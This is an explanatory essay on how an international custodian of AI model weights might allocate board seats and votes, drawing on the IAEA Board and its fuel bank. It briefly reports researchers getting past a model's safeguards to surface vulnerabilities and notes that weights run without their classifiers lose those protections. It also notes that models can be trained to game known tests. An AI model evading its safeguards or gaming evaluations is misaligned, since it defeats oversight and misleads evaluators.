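# Board seats and voting power in an international custodian of AI model weights

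## What a custodian of AI weights would decide, and how votes can be shared out

An international custodian of AI model weights would hold copies of advanced AI models on behalf of many states and decide who may use them, and when. No such custodian exists. The idea comes from some plans for international AI agreements, in which states that do not build advanced AI accept common rules in return for access to the systems that other states build. The weak point of this bargain is that the builders can withdraw access. If a custodian holds a copy, they cannot do that alone, but a good deal then depends on who sits on the custodian's board and how the board counts votes.

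Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model, often hundreds of billions of them. Training adjusts them until the model does its tasks well, and running the model means doing arithmetic with them. They fit on a handful of hard drives, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model without help from the company that trained it. Most users of the leading models never hold the weights. They send requests over the internet to computers that the company controls, and the company can stop answering or be ordered to stop by the government whose laws it obeys.

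The AI-producing powers, or producers, are the states whose companies or agencies build the most advanced models, today mainly the United States and China. Beneficiary states are members that build no such models and would rely on the custodian for access.

### The cut-off of June 2026

On 9 June 2026 the American company Anthropic released two models: Claude Fable 5, for general use, and Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of partners working on cyber defence. Three days later the US government issued an export control directive that barred all foreign nationals from both models, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately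 and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

The government had learned that researchers at Amazon could get past Fable 5's safeguards and have it point out software vulnerabilities. Anthropic tested weaker models and found that they could identify the same vulnerabilities. The company had an obvious interest in that result, but a foreign ministry would probably care less about who was right than about how the decision was made. The government's letter gave no specific details of the danger, and foreign governments had no formal part in the decision. Access also returned unevenly. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of American users, which included more than 100 companies and federal agencies according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove,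 2026). Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, but as of 30 June Anthropic was still working with the government on access to Mythos 5 for its international partners.

*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that Washington also asked OpenAI that summer to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the London defence think tank RUSI, concludes that the United States can cut off even its allies from a frontier model overnight. It predicts that more governments will try to build their own models or fall back on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

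A custodian would have helped only under certain conditions. Fable 5 was three days old when the order came, so a copy would have had to reach the custodian almost on the day of release. US export law also applies to American technology that has already left the country, so the charter would have to establish in advance that a producer gives up that claim over its deposits. Running the weights also requires chips. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted sales of AI chips to third-party data centres in countries under arms embargo and required licences for five more countries, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). A copy is of little use to a state that cannot buy the machines to run it, so a custodian would need its own computers in places where no single producer can shut them down.

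### What the benefit-sharing proposals settle

Researchers discuss such promises as benefit sharing. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) defines benefit sharing as efforts to support and accelerate international access to the economic or broader societal benefits of AI. It distinguishes three things that states or companies could share: the resources for building AI, such as computing power and data; access to finished systems; and the money that AI earns. It also describes how sharing can backfire. A country that has planned around promised benefits may end up more dependent than before if the producer suddenly withdraws them, and a producer can threaten withdrawal to extract concessions on other matters. The paper concludes that "commitment and accountability mechanisms will likely be needed". A custodian would be one such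 mechanism.

The same researchers raise the objection that the market may spread the benefits even without a custodian. In a summary of the report, Clare, Manning and Dennis point out that users in more than 150 countries have downloaded open models hundreds of millions of times. If open models stay close behind closed ones, the weights a custodian guards will have only modest value. That value depends on the size of the gap and on whether the states that now allow open release continue to allow it.

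Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2025), in *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework*, build their proposal on redistribution of economic gains, transfer of technology and skills, and non-proliferation of dangerous capabilities. The last of these pulls against the other two, and somebody has to decide, case by case, which one gives way. Neither the three options of Dennis and colleagues nor the three pillars of Adan and colleagues include a rule for who votes on that. Dennis and colleagues do call for representation of low- and middle-income countries in decisions about AI governance, which gets those countries into the room without fixing what their votes would count for. (Some proposals for other kinds of international AI body do contain voting rules.)

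### Seven decisions, two failures

The board of a custodian would have to decide on at least the following:

- Deposits: which models the custodian accepts, how it checks that a copy is complete, and how soon a producer must replace it with a newer one, since old weights lose value.
- Release: whether a beneficiary state gets use of the weights, either as a copy or through computers that the custodian controls.
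- Suspension: whether to stop a state's access, on what evidence and for how long.
- Security: where the copies are kept, who may handle them, and what happens after a breach.
- Budget: who pays for storage, guards and computing power.
- The head: who runs the staff and acts between board meetings.
- The charter: whether to amend any of the rules, including the voting rule.

A state that negotiated hard over release and suspension, which look like the important decisions, and gave way on the rest could still lose. A board that refuses to pay for computing power has in effect refused release. The custodian's head decides which evidence the board sees first, and a majority large enough to amend the charter can rewrite all the other rules.

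Such a board can fail by withholding access that its members were promised, or by releasing weights to someone who should not have them. Beneficiary states fear withholding more, for reasons that became clear in June 2026. Producers fear wrongful release, since nobody can recall a released copy, and Anthropic's account of its own models shows the danger. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model. Much of what makes Fable 5 safe for general use is a set of classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each exchange and block dangerous requests. These are separate from the weights, so a state that received only the weights could run Fable 5 without the classifiers. It would then have something close to Mythos 5, which in June 2026 was better than any other model at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities.

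Release through the custodian's own computers reduces this danger, because the custodian can keep the classifiers running and can end access. But a beneficiary state could then lose its access, so this form of release shifts risk from producers to beneficiaries. The two sides' fears also overlap, because an attack using leaked weights could just as well hit a beneficiary state. A poor state with weak cyber defences may have more to fear from such an attack than a producer does.

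### The vocabulary of votes

The table uses an imaginary custodian with 40 member states, four of them producers. It lists the three ways of allocating votes, then the rules that turn votes into decisions.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One-state-one-vote | Every member has one vote, whatever its size or contribution | The four producers have 4 votes of 40 |
| Weighted voting | Members have different numbers of votes, set by money paid, economic size or use | The producers pay 60% of the budget and have 60 votes of 100 |
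| Designated seat | A board seat that goes to a state because it meets a criterion, without election | Of 12 board seats, 4 go to the producers and the other 36 states elect 8 |
| Decision threshold | The share of votes a motion needs in order to pass | At 70%, a motion with 69 votes of 100 fails |
| Blocking minority | The smallest group of votes that can stop a motion | At a threshold of 70%, 31 votes of 100 |
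| Concurrent majorities | A motion must win separately in two or more groups | It needs 3 of the 4 producers and 19 of the 36 others, so 38 states of 40 can be in favour and lose |
| Default rule | What happens if the board reaches no decision | After a deadlock, access continues, or the state goes without |

A board can combine these rules. For example, it can have designated seats and still give each seat one vote, or it can weight votes and also require concurrent majorities. A member's share of the votes can misrepresent its influence, which depends on how often its vote would change the outcome and can be measured with a power index. In the weighted example above, a producer with 31 votes could block any motion that needs 70, so it would have a veto even if the charter didn't grant one.

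The default rule, which determines what happens when a motion fails, gets the least attention and may matter most here. Suppose a motion needs 70 votes of 100 and gets 60. If the motion was to release weights to a new applicant, and the default is no access without a decision, the applicant is refused even though a clear majority supported it. If the motion was to suspend a state that already had access, and the default is that access continues, the state keeps its access even though a clear majority voted to suspend it. The default therefore determines whether 31 votes are enough to keep a state out or to preserve its access. The American order of June 2026 made no access the default, since it took effect at once and lasted until officials chose to lift it.

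### What each rule costs

O'Neill and Peleg (2000), in *Reconciling Power and Equality*, describe a recurring dispute over how to allocate votes. Rich states demand more power because they pay more, and poor states answer with sovereign equality, the principle that all states have the same legal standing. The earliest example of weighted voting that Zamora (1980) cites in *Voting in International Economic Organizations* is the commission for navigation on the Rhine, founded in 1804, which used it to choose its chief inspector.

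Zamora's notes cite arguments of principle for and against giving every state one vote. In 1978 Amadou-Mahtar M'Bow, then head of UNESCO, argued that the richest state should have one vote, like the poorest, just as the richest citizen does in an election. Ten years earlier Barrett and Newcombe, writing on weighted voting, argued that if human beings are equal, a state with many people should have more votes than a state with few. Zamora accepts their logic but notes that it justifies votes by population, not by wealth or output. He writes that votes by wealth or output were introduced because governments gradually realised that international organisations would not function without them. This argument from necessity holds only where the strong states really could stay away.

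The law professors Posner and Sykes (2014) argue in *Voting Rules in International Organizations* that all the major voting systems are unsatisfactory. They attribute this to the difficulty of designing a system that allows efficient decisions and also protects members' legitimate interests, rather than to great-power politics. As the voting threshold rises from a bare majority towards unanimity, decision costs go up and exploitation costs go down. Decision costs are the time and bargaining needed to collect enough votes, plus the loss of good motions that fall a few votes short. Exploitation costs are the losses of members who are outvoted. Posner and Sykes suggest quadratic voting, in which members buy votes at a price that rises with the square of the number (one vote costs 1 unit, three votes cost 9). Members who care more about a motion can then cast more votes, but each extra vote costs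 more than the last. They concede that the system may be too unusual for any organisation to adopt soon.

When a custodian's default is no access, delay denies beneficiary states the access they joined to get, and they bear almost all of the decision costs. This departs from the usual assumption that a failed motion leaves things as they were and that delay is only a nuisance. Whether a threshold should be high or low therefore depends on the motion, because a high threshold for release favors producers over beneficiaries, and a high threshold for suspension does the reverse.

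Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), a research note that its author describes as rough, gives rounded shares from a dataset by the political scientists Blake and Payton. Of the 266 organisations in the dataset, founded between 1944 and 2005, about 45% used majority voting with equal votes, 35% unanimity and 20% weighted voting. These shares are simplified, since many organisations have different rules for different bodies and questions. Unanimity is more common in small organisations and in those that deal with security. Weighted voting is typical of development banks and commodity organisations, which depend on a few large lenders or producers. A custodian of AI weights would guard something dangerous and also depend on a few suppliers, so past practice is not a clear guide to whether it should use unanimity or weighted voting.

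The note also summarises how each voting rule affects membership. Unanimity makes it easy to persuade states to join but hard to get anything done afterwards. Majority voting with equal votes works quickly, but states that expect to be in the minority hesitate to join. Weighted voting makes powerful states more willing to join, but weaker ones run more risk of exploitation and comply less with the results. Forethought also reports Posner and Sykes's prediction that the more alike the members are, the lower the voting threshold they will accept. Producers and beneficiaries of AI differ greatly, which suggests high thresholds, at least for release and suspension. Among the organisations in the note, the strictest rules mostly cover money, security and charter amendments.

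The difficulty of enforcement is another reason for strict voting rules. Maggi and Morelli (2003), in *Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations*, model an organisation of sovereign members, where nobody can force a country to carry out a decision it voted against. They find that unanimity is the best rule under a wide range of conditions, because a decision that everyone wanted needs no enforcement. Their theory only partly fits a custodian of AI weights. The custodian can carry out a majority decision to release weights on its own, because it already holds a copy, but it cannot force a producer to hand over the next model.

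Instead of raising the overall threshold, the custodian could have its members vote in separate groups. Bräuninger (2003) argues that ordinary majority voting in a single body can become ineffective where a conflict is visible and lasting, and that several chambers are more likely to work if each consists of a key group with distinct interests. The divide between producers and beneficiaries is visible, but it may not last, because some beneficiary states may start building advanced models of their own. A charter that names the groups would then need amending.

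Many international boards hardly ever vote and look for consensus instead. Zamora thinks the formal rules still matter on these boards, because consensus works there because a single dissenter can force a vote and everyone knows roughly how that vote would go. He also holds that how an organisation decides directly affects whether members observe its decisions. Members are likely to disregard even rules they generally accept if they think the organisation applies them arbitrarily. This may be why powerful states concede safeguards at all. The Loop's *How legal safeguards stabilise power relations in international organisations* explains such clauses in founding treaties as concessions that powerful states make in return for the support of weaker ones.

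### No trust, no deposit

A custodian of weights has nothing to offer until producers deposit copies, whereas a development bank can open with whatever capital its members are willing to pay in. A producer that distrusts the board will deposit nothing. It will deposit only if its gain from the whole agreement, for instance the restraint of its rivals, exceeds the damage from a release it opposes multiplied by the chance of one. A beneficiary state will join only if the value of access, multiplied by the chance of getting it, exceeds what it gives up in return. Raising the threshold for release lowers both the chance of a release the producer opposes and the chance that the beneficiary gets access, so it makes the producer more willing to join and the beneficiary less willing. It's quite possible that no threshold satisfies both. The agreement would then have to attract them through different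 defaults for release and for suspension, or through limits on the form of release.

Donors have sometimes accepted an equal split. In the African Development Fund, set up in 1973, the African side received 1,000 votes and the donor countries another 1,000, although the donors supplied the money. Zamora says the donors agreed partly because their contributions were minor and the fund would not greatly affect their economies. Producers of advanced AI would be depositing something they regard as vital to their security, so the fund is weaker evidence that they would accept an equal split.

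Producers also keep power that no voting rule removes. Zamora quotes McIntyre, an earlier scholar of weighted voting, on the "invisible weighting" that gives the states with the largest interest more influence than their votes alone provide. In a custodian, a producer that loses a vote on release cannot get its old weights back, but it can withhold its next model, and the other members will know this before they vote.

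## The International Atomic Energy Agency: board seats for the most advanced states

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, has much the same two tasks as a custodian of AI weights would have. It spreads a powerful technology to states that lack it and tries to stop them from turning it into weapons. Its founders also meant it to hold dangerous material. Under Article IX of the Statute, the agency's founding treaty, members may hand over enriched uranium and plutonium, which the agency must guard and must not concentrate in any one country or region. The Board of Governors decides how the material is used. The supplying state has no right to choose the project, but it may keep the material at home until the agency asks for it.

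The IAEA's Board of Governors reserves some of its seats for the states "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy". This is the closest institutional precedent for a board that reserves seats for the producers of AI.

### How Article VI fills the seats

Every member state belongs to the General Conference, which meets once a year and gives each member one vote. The Board is smaller, with 35 members, and runs the agency between conferences. Fyhr (2024), in *Steering the Atoms for Peace and Development*, calls it the agency's most important policy body. Article VI, in the current text from the IAEA, fills it in three steps:

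1. At least 60 days before the conference, the outgoing Board designates the ten members most advanced in atomic technology, "including the production of source materials", which mainly means uranium.
2. The article divides the world into eight areas. Wherever an area contains none of the ten, the Board also designates the most advanced member of that area.
3. The General Conference elects 20 members by fixed quotas for each area, and two more for floating seats that only members of certain areas can win.

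The number of designated seats is therefore ten plus one for every area that the ten leave empty, currently 13 in total. Designated members serve for one year, and the Board can name them again any number of times. Elected members serve for two years and must then step down for at least a term. The table lists the quotas and the designations for 2025–26 from the IAEA's *Election of Members of the Board of Governors* (2025).

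| Area | Designated members, 2025–26 | Guaranteed elected seats |
|---|---|---|
| North America | Canada, United States | 0 |
| Latin America | Brazil | 5 |
| Western Europe | France, Germany, Netherlands, United Kingdom | 4 |
| Eastern Europe | Russia | 3 |
| Africa | South Africa | 4 |
| Middle East and South Asia | India | 2 |
| South East Asia and the Pacific | Australia | 1 |
| Far East | China, Japan | 1 |
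| Floating seats | none | 2 |

Each governor has one vote, so a designated seat carries no extra voting power. Decisions on the size of the budget need a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting, and all other decisions need a simple majority. These include decisions to apply the two-thirds rule to further kinds of question, so 18 of the 35 governors can raise the threshold for a whole class of decisions. Apparently they can lower it again in the same way. A custodian's charter would have to prevent this, since a high threshold offers no protection if a simple majority can remove it.

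With all 35 governors voting, the 13 designated members cannot pass anything by themselves. They can block a budget, because 12 votes against are enough, and they could stop the Board from meeting by staying away, because the quorum is 24. The first Board, in 1957, had 23 seats, 13 designated and 10 elected, so the designated members had a majority on their own. Ten of the 13 held their seats as technically advanced states, either worldwide or within their area, and the other three as producers of uranium or suppliers of technical assistance. All ten of those advanced states (counting Russia as the successor of the Soviet Union) hold designated seats again in 2025–26, together with China, Germany and the Netherlands.

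### Producers against the rest

States began disputing these seats before the agency existed, and *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew, 2026) traces the dispute through seventy years of the agency's archives. In August 1955 the United States sent a draft statute to 84 states, and from February 1956 a group of twelve met in Washington to rework it. The draft provided for a Board of 16, with five seats for the most important contributors of technical assistance and nuclear material, five for other principal producers and only six for elected members. Israel complained that no major international organisation used "so tortuous a method" to choose its governing body.

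Most of the twelve accepted some reserved seats for the leading contributors. The second group of seats, for producers, drew more objections. Burma feared a monopoly, and Denmark feared "a new division of nations into groups of unequal status". India's delegate warned that a Board dominated by a few industrial countries would create "a colonial situation as bad or worse than any" so far. Egypt asked that countries claiming superiority in atomic energy be required to prove it if that was to be the criterion.

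Belgium replied on behalf of the producers. It was then one of the main sources of uranium because of mines in its colony, the Congo. It argued that there would be no agency without the producers, so representation was "a right accruing to them as producers".

A state that deposits AI weights could reasonably make the same argument as Belgium, because a custodian is useless without deposits. But that argument justifies only a seat on the board, not a majority or a say over what happens to each deposit, which Article IX denies to suppliers. Producers also lost their separate seats under an amendment that took effect in 1973, and Belgium joined the Board in 2025 by ordinary election.

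The Statute did not adopt Egypt's request, and it neither defines "most advanced" nor sets a test for it. The twelve compromised on a board of 23 seats, which members would call the "delicate balance" for decades. At the conference that adopted the Statute in the autumn of 1956, the Philippines proposed making the three seats for producers and suppliers elected, but dropped the proposal to avoid endangering the new agency. Beneficiary states negotiating over a custodian would similarly want the institution badly enough to accept a board they dislike.

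The bargain included an unwritten understanding about three of the ten elected seats, which were floating. According to South Africa's later account, two of these were to go to Latin America and one to Africa and the Middle East, which then counted as a single area. Not every government considered itself bound. Egypt, Ethiopia, Indonesia and Syria tried to add a second elected seat for Africa and the Middle East to the Statute, but failed on what South Africa recalled as a tied vote. In the first election, in 1957, Guatemala and Peru took two of the floating seats, in line with the understanding, but Turkey took the third and Morocco lost.

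The General Conference of 1961 approved an amendment that added two elected seats and guaranteed three to Africa and the Middle East. At the same session it again failed to elect an African candidate, which India called "somewhat amazing, to put it mildly". The Board then invited Ghana and Tunisia to attend with every right except a vote, which a few governors described as second-class membership. The 1962 conference elected no African state either. Congo and Morocco won seats only after the amendment came into force in 1963.

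A majority that had just acknowledged an injustice by acclamation still voted the other way in the ballot, and stopped doing so only when the quota became law. This suggests that beneficiary states should seek a custodian's charter that specifies the number of seats for each group, even if the producers offer informal assurances.

### Six formulas and an unfinished amendment

In 1977 Bangladesh, Egypt, Libya, Nigeria and Pakistan asked for five more elected seats on the Board. Africa had 25 of the agency's 109 members but only 15% of Board seats. The United States replied that technical advancement and financial support should count as well as geography. Bangladesh's delegate said the Americans "had discovered a new definition of equitable geographical distribution". Niger used Belgium's earlier argument to support the request, saying that the regions asking for seats included the main producers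 of uranium and that it would be absurd if they could not make themselves heard.

When China joined the agency in 1984, African and Asian members had been asking for extra elected seats for seven years, and their request was still going back and forth between the Board and the conference. The Board recommended an extra designated seat for China "unanimously and even without any discussion", and the conference agreed that year. China took its seat immediately, six years before the amendment formally came into force. No one wanted an atomic agency without China on its Board, whereas each extra elected seat threatened some member's share. A custodian of AI weights would probably do the same, quickly seating a state that caught up with the leaders while states that needed access waited.

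By 1988 an informal working group was testing formulas for dividing the seats among the areas. It tried six:

- the number of member states in each area
- population
- the development of nuclear power
- capability in nuclear research
- production of uranium and other source materials
- assessed contributions to the budget

The group ended its analysis by noting "the futility of adopting any single factor" as the touchstone for an ideal Board. Formulas based on population and on power stations favour different parts of the world, and each government could work out beforehand which one suited it. From 1995 an expert group tried combining several factors and drew up a list of criteria for the designated seats. It found fair support for the list but could not agree how much weight to give each criterion, and the weights determine who gets the seats. Mayhew knows of no comparable attempt since.

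In 1999 the General Conference approved an amendment to create a Board of 43, with 18 designated seats and 25 elected ones. The amendment has still not taken effect, because two-thirds of all member states must first accept it through their own constitutional procedures. In mid-2025 the IAEA (2025) counted 68 acceptances against the 120 required.

The number of acceptances required is a share of the membership, so it rises as the membership grows. It was 96 in 2007 and has since risen by about 1.3 a year. Acceptances rose from 60 in 2017 to 68 in 2025, or one a year. At those rates the gap widens and the amendment never takes effect. This can happen without any government opposing it, because doing nothing has the same effect as refusing, and the old Board stays in place by default.

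Enthusiasm may also be low because the amendment gives its supporters less than it seems to. It adds five designated seats and only three elected ones, so the designated share of the Board would rise from 37% to 42%. A shrinking share of member states sits on the existing Board. Egypt calculated in 1983 that 23 of 60 members had been on the Board in 1957 and 34 of 103 in 1973. Today 35 of about 180 members are on it, or roughly one in five.

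A custodian could avoid part of this problem by basing the required number of acceptances on the membership on the day of the vote, or by counting silence as acceptance after some years. It could also tie the number of seats to the number of members, as Spain proposed for the IAEA in 1982. Spain's formula would have enlarged the Board as states joined, without a new amendment each time. Developing countries largely ignored the proposal and kept pressing for additional seats of their own.

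### States without an area

The 1999 amendment's second condition is that the Board adopt, and 90% of those voting in the General Conference confirm, a list assigning every member state to one of the eight areas. No official list exists. When Mayhew asked governments about a draft, some told him that even the existence of one would be too sensitive, and others said there were several drafts.

The Statute names the areas without listing the states in them. The agency's staff do not assign states to areas, and the states already in an area have no duty to let others in. A member that no area group accepts, which diplomats call "arealess", cannot stand for any of the 22 elected seats, even though it pays its dues and has a vote in the General Conference. Much of the difficulty over listing the states in each area concerns Israel. In 1998 the Arab members said they could accept any solution that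 did not place Israel in the Middle East and South Asia area before a comprehensive peace in the region.

Kazakhstan was in the same gap for other reasons. It is the world's largest producer of uranium and hosts the agency's fuel bank, a reserve of reactor fuel for states whose supply fails. Yet in 2021 it told the General Conference that it had been trying to join a group for 30 years. In 2023 it circulated a list of 17 states that belonged to no area group. That year's conference could do little more than encourage the groups to be flexible, which it did by 99 votes to 2, with 16 abstentions.

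Kazakhstan got further by putting pressure on the Far East group. Shortly before the 2025 conference, it announced that it would run for the group's elected seat, which was apparently due to go to the Philippines under the group's rota. After hard bargaining on the conference floor, the group agreed to admit Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan unless somebody objected before the Board met in November. The Philippines got the seat, and the group later admitted Kazakhstan. In September 2026, twelve states still belonged to no area.

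The Philippines won the seat, and an official welcomed the chance for countries "just embarking on our nuclear energy program" to speak up for others like them, according to the foreign ministry's *Philippines Elected to International Nuclear Body* (2025). A beneficiary of AI would recognise this reason for valuing a seat. The Philippines also called for reform of the Board.

If a custodian elects some of its board by region or interest group, its charter needs a rule that assigns every member to a group from the first day. If the groups choose their own members instead, each has, in effect, a veto over who can be elected. That veto would be easy to misuse in a body where seats affect access to something valuable.

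### Nineteen votes on Iran

On 12 June 2025 the Board passed a resolution about Iran's undeclared nuclear material by nineteen votes to three, with Russia, China and Burkina Faso voting against. Eleven governors abstained and two states did not vote. The resolution found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement, the treaty under which the agency inspects Iran's nuclear material. The IAEA (2025) referred back to that finding in a further resolution in November.

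Abstentions don't count under the Board's majority rule, so the eleven states that abstained had no effect on the result. Even by voting against, they could not have changed it, since 19 votes is more than half of the Board's 35 members. Two of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, both with designated seats on the Board, voted against and lost. The seats that Article VI reserves for advanced states carry no veto, an important difference from the Security Council that producers of AI would notice.

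After such a finding, Article XII of the Statute requires the Board to report the breach to all members, the Security Council and the UN General Assembly. If the state does not correct the breach within a reasonable time, the Board may suspend the agency's assistance and ask for the return of materials and equipment. These steps need only a simple majority. Taking away a state's rights as a member requires a recommendation from the Board and the agreement of two-thirds of those voting in the General Conference.

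If a custodian used the same rule, 18 of 35 states, or fewer if some abstained, could cut a country off from AI that its hospitals and ministries depended on. The country would keep its membership and vote, but these would do little to make up for the lost access. Beneficiary states should therefore look closely at the threshold for suspending access as well as the one for expulsion, which charters tend to make harder.

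The Board has struggled to make Iran comply. Israeli and American attacks later that month destroyed or badly damaged Iran's enrichment plants. A year later, according to Dawn's *IAEA board passes resolution demanding Iran report uranium stocks* (2026), Iran had still not told the agency what had become of its enriched uranium or let inspectors back into the bombed sites, and the Board passed another resolution ordering it to do so. A custodian that ran the models on its own computers could carry out a suspension itself within minutes. If it had handed over a copy of the weights, it would have to rely on resolutions about material it could not inspect, as the IAEA does.

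### The case for a small board

The usual defence of the Board is that a small body of technically capable states is better able to act than a large one. India, which opposed domination by the industrial countries, accepted part of this argument in 1969, when it agreed that geographical representation had to be combined with the direct and continuous participation of the most advanced states. The United States made the case at greater length in a paper circulated in a working group of 1986–87, when several proposals would have enlarged the Board to 44 members. It expected a larger Board to make consensus harder, meetings more difficult to schedule and administration more expensive. It also expected that the chair would come under more pressure, that members would rely more on bargaining between political blocs, and that the Board might gradually become a legislature instead of an executive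 body.

Italy, Belgium, Portugal, Spain and Sweden replied with a paper arguing that a larger Board would satisfy Africa and the Middle East and South Asia, bring in more medium-sized states and improve transparency. They also expected it to ease the pressure on the chair, while the other side expected it to increase that pressure. The Board had already grown from 23 members to 35, but judging by Mayhew's summary, neither paper seems to have compared how it worked before and after.

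The argument is stronger on size than on expertise. Article VI gives seats to advanced states but sets no qualifications for their governors, who may be career diplomats with no background in physics. A board could get technical competence by requiring it of individual governors or consulting a panel of specialists, while leaving the seats open to any member state.

A custodian would need to act quickly mostly in emergencies, for example if a state used the weights in a cyberattack or a copy leaked. It would then have to respond within hours, and a board of 15 governments could hardly consult their capitals much faster than a board of 35. It would be sensible to let the custodian's head stop access immediately and have the board confirm or reverse the order within a few days. Decisions about releasing the weights to new applicants are less urgent, so a slightly larger board would do little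 harm there. The need for speed therefore has little bearing on who should have a seat.

### Who is most advanced in AI?

A custodian's charter could copy Article VI almost word for word and reserve seats for the members "most advanced in AI technology", but it would then have to define that phrase. If it means building the strongest models, the United States and China lead. If chips are the counterpart of uranium, South Korea has a claim for its memory chips, the Netherlands for the machines that print the most advanced circuits, and Taiwan for making most of the leading chips, though few governments recognise it as a state. Measuring computing power would favour countries with cheap electricity and large data centres, while measuring published research would bring in others, such as Britain and Canada. These criteria would be new versions of the IAEA's six formulas and would probably lead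 to the same result.

A ranking of countries would be much less stable for AI than it was for nuclear technology. Companies build the leading AI models, so a country's rank could change because a firm was sold or moved its headquarters. A ranking can also go out of date within months, while the Board designates its members once a year and has kept almost the same list since 1957.

The number of reserved seats might matter more than the criterion. Article VI reserves seats for ten advanced states, even if fewer than ten are near the frontier. In AI, most of those ten would be beneficiaries with good universities and some data centres, and they might well side with the other beneficiaries. If there were only two top seats, for the United States and China, the regional clause would add the most advanced member from each of the six remaining areas. Today's leading producers would then hold only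 two of the eight designated seats. Beneficiary states that dislike the principle of designation could still gain considerable influence from this version of it.

The IAEA's outgoing Board judges which states are the most advanced, and the states under assessment already sit on it. Iran has complained since 2015 of a "self-perpetuating, quasi-permanent membership", and the list of members supports the complaint. Outsiders cannot check the Board's ranking because it has specified only once, in 1957, which designated members were among the most advanced in the world and which held their seats as leaders of an area.

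Designated seats do not seem to go strictly to the most advanced state in each region. Brazil and Argentina appear to take turns in Latin America's seat. Brazil held it in 1957, Argentina in 1963, and Brazil in 1973 and again in 2025, and each time the other country sat on the Board as an elected member. In 1977 the Board gave Africa's designated seat to Egypt instead of South Africa, which had the more advanced nuclear programme but also had apartheid. Many people would approve of that decision, but it shows that a majority can set aside a technical criterion, and a later majority may do so for worse reasons.

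The Bank for International Settlements avoids such judgements by reserving seats for its founding central banks, but this freezes the list. A custodian could instead hire independent evaluators to test the models and publish the scores, which would meet Egypt's old demand for proof. But producers can train a model to do well on a known test, or hide their best one, and the board would still choose the evaluators.

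Deposits might be a more promising criterion. A state would hold a reserved seat only while it had, within the past year, given the custodian a model whose test results came within a set margin of those of the best model it held. This follows Belgium's argument that producers should get seats because the institution needs what they supply. Producers would lose their seats if they stopped supplying models, so they would have a reason to keep depositing new ones even after losing a vote. But a board with a majority of depositors could set the margin so narrowly that no newcomer qualified.

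## The nuclear fuel bank: a release decision taken without a board vote

A custodian's members would normally expect to vote on each release, however its board seats are filled. The IAEA, by contrast, can sell a member state reactor fuel from the stock it owns in Oskemen, eastern Kazakhstan, without a vote of its Board. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) names this fuel bank among the precedents for a body that would bring advanced AI to countries that lack it.

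Most power reactors run on low-enriched uranium. Natural uranium contains less than 1% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and enrichment raises the share to between 3% and 5%. The same machines can enrich uranium further to make material for a bomb. A country that fears losing its fuel supply for political reasons has a reason to build its own enrichment plant, but other countries may fear that the plant will be used for weapons. The bank's supporters hoped that a guaranteed supply would make such plants unnecessary.

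The bank opened in October 2019 and holds 90 metric tons of low-enriched uranium in 60 steel cylinders, which according to the IAEA is enough to power a large city for three years. It is a last resort for states whose supply fails in exceptional circumstances and that can't buy fuel anywhere else, so it does not disrupt the ordinary market.

The investor Warren Buffett provided the first $50 million through the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a private American organisation, on condition that IAEA members add $100 million. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *LEU fuel bank in Kazakhstan is inaugurated* (2017) lists their contributions as $50 million from the United States, about $32 million from the European Union, $10 million each from Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates, and $5 million from Norway. The NTI made its offer in 2006, the Board approved the bank in 2010, and the first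 fuel arrived in 2019. Uranium stays usable for that long, but an AI model deposited on the same timetable would be obsolete.

### Five conditions and one official

A state can buy from the bank if it meets five conditions, which the IAEA publishes:

1. Exceptional circumstances have disrupted the supply of fuel to a nuclear power plant.
2. The state cannot get the fuel on the market, from another state or by any other means.
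3. The agency's latest annual safeguards report found that the state had not diverted any declared nuclear material.
4. The Board has no safeguards issue concerning the state under consideration.
5. The state has a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which opens all its peaceful nuclear activities to inspection.

The Director General, who heads the agency's staff, decides whether a request meets them and keeps the Board informed. The state then signs a supply agreement and pays the full cost of restocking the bank before the cylinders leave. Under the agreement, the state may use the uranium only as fuel for a power reactor. The state may not enrich the uranium further, reprocess it or pass it on unless the agency consents.

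Payment in advance could be a serious obstacle. Nuclear Engineering International valued a similar Russian reserve, 120 tons at Angarsk in Siberia, at roughly $250 million. At that price the whole stock in Kazakhstan would cost about $190 million, and a poor country would have to find the money for its share during an energy crisis.

The Board wrote the conditions, and the fourth also gives it back some of the power it gave up. That condition excludes any state with an open issue, even if the Board has not found a breach. Iran is the obvious case. *US and allies push IAEA board to report Iran to UN Security Council* (Murphy and Irish, 2026) reports that in September 2026, fifteen months after the Board found Iran in breach, the United States, Britain, France and Germany sought a resolution reporting it to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. The agency has since referred Iran,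 according to *Calls to quit NPT grow in Iran as critics warn of strategic trap* (Sinaiee, 2026). Few governments would now want Iran to receive nuclear fuel on easy terms, but the same condition would exclude a state whose issue stayed open for years because its rivals on the Board wanted it open.

The conditions became stricter during the negotiations. Goldschmidt (2009), in *Assurance of Nuclear Fuel Supply*, criticised an early draft that required safeguards only on the fuel itself, which would have let in states outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). The draft also excluded a state only if the Board was considering a "specific report" about it. Goldschmidt, who had run the agency's safeguards department, noted that inspectors might have found undeclared material without writing such a report. The final conditions closed both gaps. Goldschmidt would also have preferred to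 require the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors wider access, but the final conditions don't.

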